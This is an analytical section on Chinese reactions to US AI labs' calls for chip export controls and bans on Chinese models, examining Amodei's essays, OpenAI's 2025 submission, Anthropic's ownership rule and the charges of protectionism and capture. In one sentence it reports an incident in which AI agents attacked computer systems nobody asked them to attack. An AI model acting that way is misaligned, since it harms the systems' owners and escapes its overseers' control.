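# Chinese responses to US AI labs' calls for chip controls and bans on Chinese models

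## What the US labs asked for and why

Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, are two of the American "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2025 and 2026, leaders of both asked the US government to restrict China's access to the chips that AI runs on. OpenAI also proposed banning some uses of Chinese models, and Anthropic stopped selling its own models to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Both gave national security as the reason, and Anthropic later tied the restrictions to the safety of AI itself. Many Chinese officials, journalists, scholars and engineers replied that the labs were presenting commercial or national ambitions as safety concerns. Much of the dispute has relied on headlines and partial quotations, so this section begins with the labs' own texts.

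### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek set off the exchange by releasing two models, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. V3 is a language model trained almost entirely on large amounts of text. R1 adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and learns to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek said V3 cost about $6 million to train, far less than people thought American models cost. After R1's release, shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent.

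DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run them on their own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, whose weights stay on the company's servers while customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). A competitor can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The competitor sends the closed model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no access to the weights.

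US export controls forbid the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, or require a license for it. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained in written testimony to the House science committee that the October 2022 controls covered chips above set thresholds on two measures, total processing power and the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, a weaker version of its H100 chip, so it could keep selling to China within the rules. The US government banned the H800 a year later. A third chip, the H20, was still legal to sell when DeepSeek released R1.

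### Amodei's January 2025 essay

Within about a week of R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more after DeepSeek than before. He was responding to the view that the controls were pointless if a Chinese company could match American models for $6 million.

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more computing power, or compute, to train them. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. An idea that doubles efficiency would let developers match the $10 million model for $5 million. Amodei guessed that these improvements together were cutting costs about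 fourfold a year.

DeepSeek's achievement was ordinary on that trend. Amodei judged V3 to be weaker than the best American models of a year earlier by roughly a factor of two on the scaling curve. A year of normal progress would cut the training cost to a quarter, and the lower quality would halve it again, so a cost one-eighth of the American figure would fit the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of mid-2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million (Amodei would not give the number), it cost five times as much as V3's $6 million, a smaller gap than the trend predicts. The $6 million also covered only one training run. Allen independently makes the same point, adding that the figure omits the hundreds of experiments before the final run and so is not comparable with American companies' total spending. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm,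 DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H800 and H20), worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had.

Amodei used DeepSeek's efficiency to argue for controls. He reasoned that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model, because each gain in intelligence is worth so much to them. Once an efficiency technique spreads, it helps a lab with a million chips just as it helps a lab with fifty thousand, so the gap between them stays the same. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain American companies would have the chips, but thought China's access depended entirely on the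 controls, since he did not expect Chinese-made chips to compete any time soon.

He then described two possible futures. If China gets the millions of chips, the world will be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. He thought China would probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, and so might turn parity in AI into a general lead. If China does not get the chips, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time, with such AI only in the United States and its allies. That temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

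Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's chips appeared to be a mix of chips sold before a ban, chips that were still legal to sell, such as the H20, which he wanted banned too, and some that had very likely been smuggled. He did not think this showed that the controls had failed, because they were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a trader can hide $1 billion of business, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder.

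Amodei's essay supports some of its claims much better than others. He gave numbers for the cost trend, and Allen's testimony supports his point about the headline figure. He spent only a sentence or two on the claim that China would turn equality in AI into a "commanding lead", and hedged it with "seems likely" and "could". In a footnote, he wrote that the goal is to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. He did not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries; they seemed to him "smart, curious researchers" who answer to an authoritarian government. But he also said plainly that he preferred a future in which the US and its allies could take a "commanding and long-lasting lead" in world affairs, a preference that readers in Beijing could object to without assuming hidden motives.

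### OpenAI's March 2025 submission

OpenAI made its request six weeks later, in response to the Trump administration's call for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president for global affairs sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy fifteen pages on regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI (Lehane, 2025).

Nearly all of the requests refer to China. Lehane called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the company to manipulate them. "State-controlled" might mean that the state owns DeepSeek, directs its work, or can legally make demands it cannot refuse. Lehane did not say which he meant, but the support he offered, that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek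 to hand over user data on demand, fits only the last.

The proposed bans rely on the three tiers into which the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted countries for chip exports. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but expand Tier I to cover American allies and other countries committed to "democratic AI principles". Tier III consisted of China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

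| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and of Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks" | Operators of data centers that rely on American technology | Tier I countries |
| "Coordinate global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the CCP, including Huawei chips | Any government that Washington could persuade | Worldwide |
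| Deny access to "democratic AI systems" | Users in China and its close partners | Tier III countries |
| Keep the chip controls and perhaps extend them to chips for running models and for reinforcement learning, and to components for making chips and data centers | Exporters | Sales to Tier III countries |

The proposed ban on models is narrower than most of the coverage suggested. It appears in a list of security requirements that "could" apply to data centers, and Lehane did not ask Washington to stop ordinary Americans from using DeepSeek. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* describes a request to ban DeepSeek in governments, militaries and intelligence services, but the submission contains no such request. The closest passage would forbid data centers from dealing with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries.

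Even within that narrower scope, the wording is ambiguous. Wiggers (2025) pointed out in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* that it is unclear whether "models" meant DeepSeek's online service, the weights that anyone can download, or both. A person who uses the online service sends data to DeepSeek, where it is subject to Chinese law, while a company that downloads the weights and runs them in Germany sends DeepSeek nothing. Lehane's argument about user data therefore fits the online service but barely applies to the weights. His argument about manipulation would cover both, since a developer could train harmful behavior into a model before releasing it. It is also unclear whether the phrase about violating user privacy picks out only the Chinese models that do so or describes all of them. If it picks out only some, the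 company in Germany could run DeepSeek's weights after checking them, but if it describes all of them, the company could not run the weights at all.

Lehane was open about OpenAI's commercial aims. The "global bans" on Huawei chips appear under the words "To expand market share in Tier I countries", and the export chapter describes the world in sales terms, as total and serviceable addressable markets. Lehane also cited China to support OpenAI's other requests. If Chinese developers can train on copyrighted material and American ones cannot, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also argued from competition with China that federal law should override state AI laws. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that Anthropic answered the same government request and also raised concerns about R1. Its summary of OpenAI's response stresses the political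 and economic threat.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its own sales restrictions. Its terms of service already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting around the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled, through ownership, from places where Anthropic does not sell, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

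Anthropic will not sell to a Singapore software firm that is 60 percent owned by a Shanghai company, even if the firm's staff, servers and customers are all in Singapore. Holding the stake through a Cayman Islands company makes no difference, because indirect ownership counts. If the Shanghai company owned 40 percent, the firm would fall below Anthropic's 50 percent line and would ordinarily remain a customer. But that line is one instance of a broader test of "control", which a minority owner might still have if it appoints most of the board. Anthropic published no method for deciding such cases.

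Anthropic gave several reasons for the rule. It said companies controlled by authoritarian states face legal requirements to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. These companies could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military. They could also distill Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries". This last reason is commercial, and the same announcement listed China among "adversarial nations". The rule also cost Anthropic paying customers, which makes its motives harder to explain simply.

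Three months later Chhabra (2025) testified to a Senate committee, on Anthropic's behalf, that no other frontier lab had adopted such a rule. His main point was that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

### The September 2026 essay

When Amodei returned to the subject at length, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), his main topic had become the need to slow AI down. He was alarmed that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside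 every frontier lab, coordination on safety standards and speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

As part of this plan, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. A ban on sales alone would not stop a Chinese lab from renting time on chips in another country. Amodei also wanted action against distillation and the theft of model weights. Stolen weights would give a thief the finished model without the cost of training it. Days earlier, the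 FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, an accusation that China's Commerce Ministry called groundless (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, ABC News).

Amodei believed that these measures, if the United States carried them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online quotes that sentence near the top of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In the January 2025 essay, Amodei had forecast the lead with several "mights". Here he stated it as a purpose, in a text that also called cooperation with China necessary. He held to both positions in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described the third step as coordination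 with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" and welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

### The security case

The labs' best argument is that staying ahead of China makes it possible to slow AI down, even though the two goals seem opposed.

The argument is that training very capable AI carelessly endangers everyone, and a lab with a rival close behind has no time to be careful. Amodei made this point in early 2025, when Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked him in an interview how someone who had warned for years about racing could favor export controls. He replied that the two were not really opposed, since the race that worried him was one in which the United States and China were evenly matched. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes the September 2026 essay as arguing that democracies can slow down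 only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American labs could spend a combined nine months on making their systems safe. Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so by his reckoning nine months would be too short, and each month that the controls add to the lead could go to safety work.

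Chips are easier to restrict than ideas, which spread through papers, or people, who change jobs. Training frontier models takes very large numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make, nearly all of them in the United States or allied countries. In a 2026 policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic said Chinese models stay close to the American ones despite this gap because of smuggling, rented foreign data centers and distillation through thousands of fake accounts. If that is right, the remedy is to close those routes, and the September 2026 list follows from that reasoning.

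Finally, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control of AI that American companies were working to prevent. If they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The argument depends on Chinese engineers being unable to refuse their government, not on any ill will of theirs. Even if Anthropic profited from every restriction it asked for, that would not make the argument wrong.

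The labs' case also depends on American companies using a longer lead to slow down, when they could as easily use it to run further ahead. Before September 2026, none of the requests came with a commitment to slow down. The case also assumes that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, which Amodei asserted but the quoted passages do not demonstrate. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education and accepts that the United States must keep pace with China, questioned the link between a better model and military domination. He argued that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and that an advantage in models may vanish with the next release. He added a danger that the labs' case leaves out, which is that Beijing may see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and act while it still can.

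### Who speaks in "Chinese responses"

The replies to these texts come from people in very different positions, and only the ministries speak for the state. ABC News reported that when reporters asked about the September 2026 essay, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned in general terms against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Commerce Ministry responded more sharply, seeing proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Such statements are reliable evidence of official policy but poor evidence of what anyone in China privately thinks.

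State media follow the official line but address different audiences. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers. It joined a dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 with an opinion piece by Li Yang, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). The Global Times, a tabloid from the publisher of the Party's People's Daily, has English and Chinese editions. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script", 2026) addressed domestic readers. Stan attributes a commentary with nearly the same headline to the Global Times. State outlets freely reprint one another, so several articles may represent a single opinion.

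Scholars write analyses under their own institutions' names, such as the Fudan University study that compares Anthropic's policy proposals with its commercial interests. They also give quotes to state newspapers, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University did for the Global Times report that People's Daily Online republished. Because an editor picks the topic and the sentences for a newspaper report, a scholar's agreement with its headline counts for less than an argument worked out at length elsewhere.

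Commercial technology outlets such as Huxiu and 36Kr have more freedom in what they publish, and engineers writing online have the most, though they face limits too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on the messaging platform WeChat in September 2026. Liu bitterly attacked Anthropic. He also cut short a passage about a possible communist future, saying he worried it would not get past the censors. Commenters on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and on the social network Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supported him.

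Denouncing Anthropic carries little risk for a Chinese engineer, but censorship presumably makes it much riskier to write that Washington was right to withhold chips. The scarcity of Chinese voices in favor of the controls is therefore weak evidence that nobody supports them. Censorship does not show that the anger is insincere or orchestrated, however. Zhang reports that DeepSeek neither endorsed Liu's post nor asked him to remove it, and the post was still up five days after he published it.

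## The reading that the labs were protecting their market

Many of the Chinese replies rest on a commercial argument, that American companies were losing ground to cheaper rivals and asked their government for help. No single writer sets out every step. Pieced together from several of them, the argument runs like this:

1. Chinese models are nearly as good as the best American ones and cost far less.
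2. Anthropic and OpenAI live mainly on selling access to closed models, so a cheap substitute takes their customers or forces them to cut prices.
3. Each restriction they asked for would make Chinese models weaker or harder to get.
4. The labs therefore stood to gain from every restriction.
5. So safety was the pretext, and the market was the reason.

Step 5 is about why the labs acted, but steps 1 to 4 only cover who gains. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from strict fire codes and may still be sincere, and right, about fires. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the labs would not have made their requests if no money had been at stake. Chinese writers looked for that evidence mostly in the timing of the requests and in what Anthropic needed from customers, investors and the government.

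Step 1 has become easier to defend since January 2025. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, cited a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. Qi also quoted JPMorgan analysts, who judged that the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the American frontier while costing much less to run, though the US still led in capability. There is also some evidence for step 2. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has confirmed that the company uses Chinese models because they are cheaper.

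Step 3 fits some measures better than others. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese developers in every market. But Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't reduce a Chinese competitor's sales and may increase them, since a Singapore firm that loses Claude can turn to DeepSeek.

### The essay on Amodei's hostility

The most detailed early version of the argument is a Chinese essay that answered Amodei's January 2025 text. GenAI Assembling, a group that runs events for AI founders in California and writes about "a more open AI ecosystem", published it in English as *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* A longer English version, which reads like machine translation, appeared on the cryptocurrency site Coinlive as *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI*. The author remains unidentified, as the English versions carry no byline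 and do not name the Chinese outlet that first ran the essay. Coinlive's listing credits JinseFinance, which may only have passed it on.

The writer first contrasts Amodei's call for a "unipolar" world with his description, a few months earlier, of how AI could cure diseases and end poverty. The writer then asks why Amodei granted that DeepSeek-V3 was a real innovation but refused to say the same of R1, which had attracted more attention.

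The writer's explanation is that R1 made Anthropic's next product awkward to launch. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, and Amodei had played down the need for one, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already reasoned as well as OpenAI's o1 on some tasks. Like o1, R1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning. DeepSeek had also done this without the method Amodei had helped to invent, which uses human ratings of a model's answers. R1 was also cheap, so customers would compare Anthropic's next model with it and ask what the new model had cost to train and whether its price could come down. The writer calls Claude's API the most expensive in the world and DeepSeek's close to the cheapest.

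Anthropic also had a larger stake, because it had built its strategy on scaling up computing power. If clever engineering could replace much of that power, the company's main advantage over a poorer competitor would shrink. The writer describes American brute force and Chinese efficiency as two routes in something close to a life-and-death contest.

In the longer version on Coinlive, the writer adds a different motive, winning the US government as a customer. Safety helps Anthropic sell to companies, but the government is the buyer it most wants. Anthropic had no part in Stargate, the data-center project that President Trump announced in January 2025 with OpenAI and SoftBank. Amodei had also backed a California AI safety bill that much of Silicon Valley opposed, and so had few friends among Trump's technology advisers. Cutting off China's chips was the proposal the White House would find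 easiest to understand, so calling for it might get Amodei a hearing there. This motive would hold even if DeepSeek took no customers from Anthropic, and it explains the demand for chip controls better than wounded pride over R1 does.

In the longer version, the writer correctly predicted that Anthropic would build reasoning into its next flagship model instead of selling a separate reasoning model. On February 24, 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer immediately or reason at length first. But it cost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so R1 had not forced the price down.

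The essay is weaker on what Amodei wrote. According to the writer, Amodei used a rumor of 50,000 smuggled chips to prove that V3 could not have cost $6 million. But Amodei treated $6 million as roughly on trend, and mentioned the chips, only some of which he thought smuggled, to describe DeepSeek's total resources. The timing is also a problem, because Amodei opened his January essay by recalling that he had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and the writer dates that earlier article to January 6, two weeks before R1 came out. The writer even tells Chinese readers not to be angry, because Amodei "has always been like this". Amodei's support for stronger controls therefore cannot have come from alarm over R1, though commercial worry could explain the tone and timing of his January essay.

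Amodei also wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". The writer takes this as a denial made out of fear. But calling DeepSeek a grave threat to his company would also have counted as fear, so Amodei's remark doesn't show whether he was afraid.

### What the price gap came to

The writer gives no prices, but the companies published them. Developers pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and the rate is higher for text the model produces than for text they send it. Suppose a company in January 2025 wants summaries of 1,000 documents. If each document is 10,000 tokens long and each summary is 1,000, the job uses 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output. With a reasoning model, the company also pays for the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The table assumes 3,000 tokens of reasoning per document,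 which raises the output to 4 million tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out | Output billed | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | 1 million | $45.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 4 million | $14.26 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 4 million | $390.00 |

On this job Claude costs about three times as much as R1. If R1 did no reasoning at all, its bill would fall to $7.69 and the ratio would rise to nearly six. OpenAI's o1 costs about twenty-seven times as much as R1, so on price alone OpenAI had far more to fear from R1 than Anthropic did. The claim that Claude was the world's most expensive model is also false for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it was closer to true for Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus, at $15 for input and $75 for output.

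By 2026 Anthropic's position looked different. Figures from two outlets that were attacking the company suggest that it could charge more than its competitors and still keep a large share of developers. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), by staff reporters at Science and Technology Daily, cited an analysis of eleven leading models by the American company Morph. The analysis found that generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, reported in August that 39 percent of the world's developers, and 47 percent of those in the United States, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's sales had not collapsed, so the threat was to its future growth and margins.

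### How the charge developed between 2025 and 2026

Chinese commentary took time to settle on the commercial explanation. In February 2025, ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected Chinese reactions to the newsletter's interview with Amodei, and most of the complaints were political. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety mattered but warned of people who used it as a "shield" for technological hegemony.

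In *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025), CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English service, only relayed Lehane's warnings from OpenAI's March 2025 submission, with an occasional sceptical "claimed" or "alleging", and did not suggest why OpenAI had made them. The submission might have seemed an easier target for the accusation that OpenAI was protecting its market, since Lehane had put the proposed bans on Huawei chips under a heading about market share.

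In the US, the Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of researchers at Georgia Tech, called OpenAI's submission "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it used trade policy to build up the power of the state. The group argued that OpenAI wanted to become a national champion and used alignment with democratic values to mean "using our product". It also pointed out that OpenAI contradicted itself by defining democratic AI partly by free and fair competition while asking Washington to shut out a competitor. However, the group overstated the request. The passage in question is part of a list of possible requirements for data centers, but the group took it as a call to ban the use of Chinese models throughout the Tier I countries.

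When Anthropic announced its ownership rule that September, Liang and Hu (2025) left the motive open in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. They said the company might have acted from "corporate self-awareness" or under political pressure, and they urged American companies not to become pawns. Their main complaint was that Anthropic was harming itself by giving up hundreds of millions of dollars and the experience it could have gained in one of the world's largest AI markets. They also predicted that the ban would do Chinese AI no harm. Their account conflicts with the reading that Anthropic was protecting its market, because it describes a ban that would lose the company revenue and do little to protect it from Chinese competitors.

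Nine months later the same newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, offered a commercial explanation in an article edited by Liang. Anthropic had just published its policy paper on two scenarios for 2028. The reporters wrote that the company wanted to raise its own standing by describing Chinese progress as dependent on American chips and distillation, and to weaken its competitors through government restrictions. They also thought it wanted foreign sales, because the paper urged Washington to promote American AI abroad. They added that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and advised it to cut its prices instead.

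This is not necessarily a contradiction, because Anthropic's requests had changed too. The ownership rule had reduced Anthropic's own sales, whereas most of what it asked for in 2026 would reduce those of other companies. The point about foreign markets is the strongest of the three. Promoting American exports does not slow down a dangerous technology, so the safety argument does not support it. Anthropic would have to defend export promotion on the separate ground that other countries should not become dependent on Chinese AI.

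However, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that the Global Times, People's Daily and Xinhua present criticism of Chinese technology as jealousy, whatever security concern lies behind it. If state outlets explain nearly every critic's views this way, the word "anxiety" in the headline adds little evidence about Amodei's motives. Evidence that the labs were protecting their market has to come from particulars, such as the prices and the request for help with exports.

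### The experts of September 2026

After Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, the Global Times asked a series of Chinese experts about it. In its September 14 article, which People's Daily Online republished, Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, stayed close to the argument of early 2025. She said that Chinese open-source models were improving quickly and challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, on performance and in the worldwide developer community, so Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage by keeping Chinese companies away from advanced American models and technology. Xiao was more careful than the headline, which described the proposals as "driven by commercial interests". She said that Amodei's remarks reflected several considerations, "including commercial ones".

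Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies have a good short-term reason to advertise their own products as dangerous, which companies do not usually do. In his view, once people believe that a technology will decide national security and the future of civilization, they see its maker as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. The government then gives the company more attention, the barriers to entering the industry rise, and so does the company's valuation. This argument would hold even if China had no AI industry. Liu added that the long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously.

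Other writers tied the talk of danger to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Yuyuan Tantian reported that the company would tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues pointed out that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, filed confidentially for the share sale on June 1, and called on June 4 for the leading labs to slow down or pause together. The data in that call, such as Claude writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, could both alarm regulators and impress investors. Yao and colleagues also noted that Amodei had not signed the well-known 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

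A company spends months preparing a share sale, and almost anything it publishes in that time will fall close to some financial milestone, so the dates are only suggestive. The share sale may explain how forcefully Anthropic spoke in 2026, but it does not explain why Amodei was already asking for chip controls in January 2025, about seventeen months before the filing.

The second Global Times article, by Qi, appeared on September 16. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, thought the American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. He said a leader whose lead is shrinking would like all the others to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a story packaged to protect capital, and a way for companies to save face when huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Qi sums up the experts' view with the word "protectionist",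 which is fair to both men, though neither is quoted using it.

Ma and Li's reading has trouble explaining why Amodei's plan would also slow American labs, including his own, since a tariff doesn't slow the industry it protects. Ma, however, predicted that no company would really slow down, and said each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. His version is easier to test than most, because a lab that held back its models, to its real disadvantage, would be evidence against it.

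### Protectionism and regulatory capture

These writers make two charges that are easily confused, protectionism and regulatory capture. Protectionism is the use of public rules to keep out foreign competitors. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules they must obey to serve their own interests. Banning Chinese models from American data centers would be protectionist, and a small American developer might gain from it as much as OpenAI. If every new model, foreign or domestic, instead had to pass a safety audit costing $10 million, Anthropic could easily pay for it but a start-up could not. If Anthropic had helped write the rule for that reason, it would be regulatory capture, whether the start-up was American or Chinese.

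| Writer | Charge | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the early 2025 essay (Coinlive) | Protectionism, and a bid for government contracts | No reasoning model, high prices, a strategy built on scale |
| Internet Governance Project | Protectionism | OpenAI praised free competition while asking for bans |
| Liang and Hu | Neither | The ownership rule hurt Anthropic itself |
| Science and Technology Daily | Protectionism, and state help with exports | Prices, and the requests in the 2028 paper |
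| Fudan University | Mostly capture | A pause would raise barriers for newcomers |
| Xiao Qian | Protectionism | Competition from open-source models |
| Liu Shaoshan | Close to capture | Talk of danger raises barriers and valuation |
| Ma Jihua and Li Yong | Protectionism | The leaders want others to slow down |

The first charge fits OpenAI's submission much better than the second does. Lehane asked for more rules against Chinese companies and fewer at home, where he wanted federal law to override state laws. Amodei's September 2026 essay is open to both charges because it proposes both a chip ban aimed at China and outside evaluators inside every frontier lab.

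Yao and colleagues come closest to a full account of capture, but whether a pause would keep newcomers out, as they claim, depends on how governments designed it. The pause that Anthropic described would bind well-resourced labs at the frontier. A company two years behind could keep working and reduce the leaders' lead. The pause would hurt newcomers only if it also stopped them or imposed costly checks on everyone.

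Distinguishing the charges also shows where the American companies split. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on such models and denied that he was protecting the company's closed models. OpenAI's signature counts against the accusation that "the US labs" as a group were trying to suppress open models.

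### American critics as witnesses

Nearly all these writers cite Americans in support, presumably because a Chinese newspaper sounds self-interested when it accuses an American company of greed. An American investor who says the same cannot be speaking out of loyalty to Beijing. Some critics also reached the suspicion independently. Within days of R1's release, the American AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China's Victor Gao* that DeepSeek "definitely has [Amodei] rattled".

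But many of these sources have interests of their own. Liang and Hu quote an Nvidia spokesperson who told American firms to innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The spokesperson was answering Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling, but Liang and Hu applied the remark to the ban on Chinese-owned customers. Nvidia loses sales whenever Washington tightens the chip controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If a commercial interest discredits Anthropic's case for the controls, it equally discredits Nvidia's case against them.

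The early 2025 essay quotes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump, on the contrast between closed, politically manipulative companies and open ones. But Andreessen accepted the race with China and objected to closed AI as the wrong way for the United States to win it. Yao and colleagues cite Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's policy approach "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, and three months after their study appeared he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

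The Global Times article of September 14 cites, via the BBC, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. That accusation is closer to regulatory capture than to protection against China. Palihapitiya hosts the podcast *All-In* with David Sacks, the Trump adviser whom Yao and colleagues quote making a similar point, so the two are hardly independent sources.

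The same article says that The Atlantic "raised similar questions". In the sentences it quotes, the magazine's writer predicted that some people would dismiss Amodei's essay and described how skeptics and enthusiasts for faster AI saw it. Those sentences don't show that the writer shared the suspicion.

None of these remarks, as quoted, contains information from inside Anthropic. They show that people who know the industry find the commercial motive plausible, but the argument was already plausible without them. They are also a selective sample, because some of Anthropic's American critics reject the idea that its stated concerns are a pretext. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, argued in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company's papers on China read like religious doctrine, with an "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". His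 criticism is as harsh as anything in the Global Times, but it treats the company's beliefs as sincere.

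## The reading that the labs were serving US containment of China

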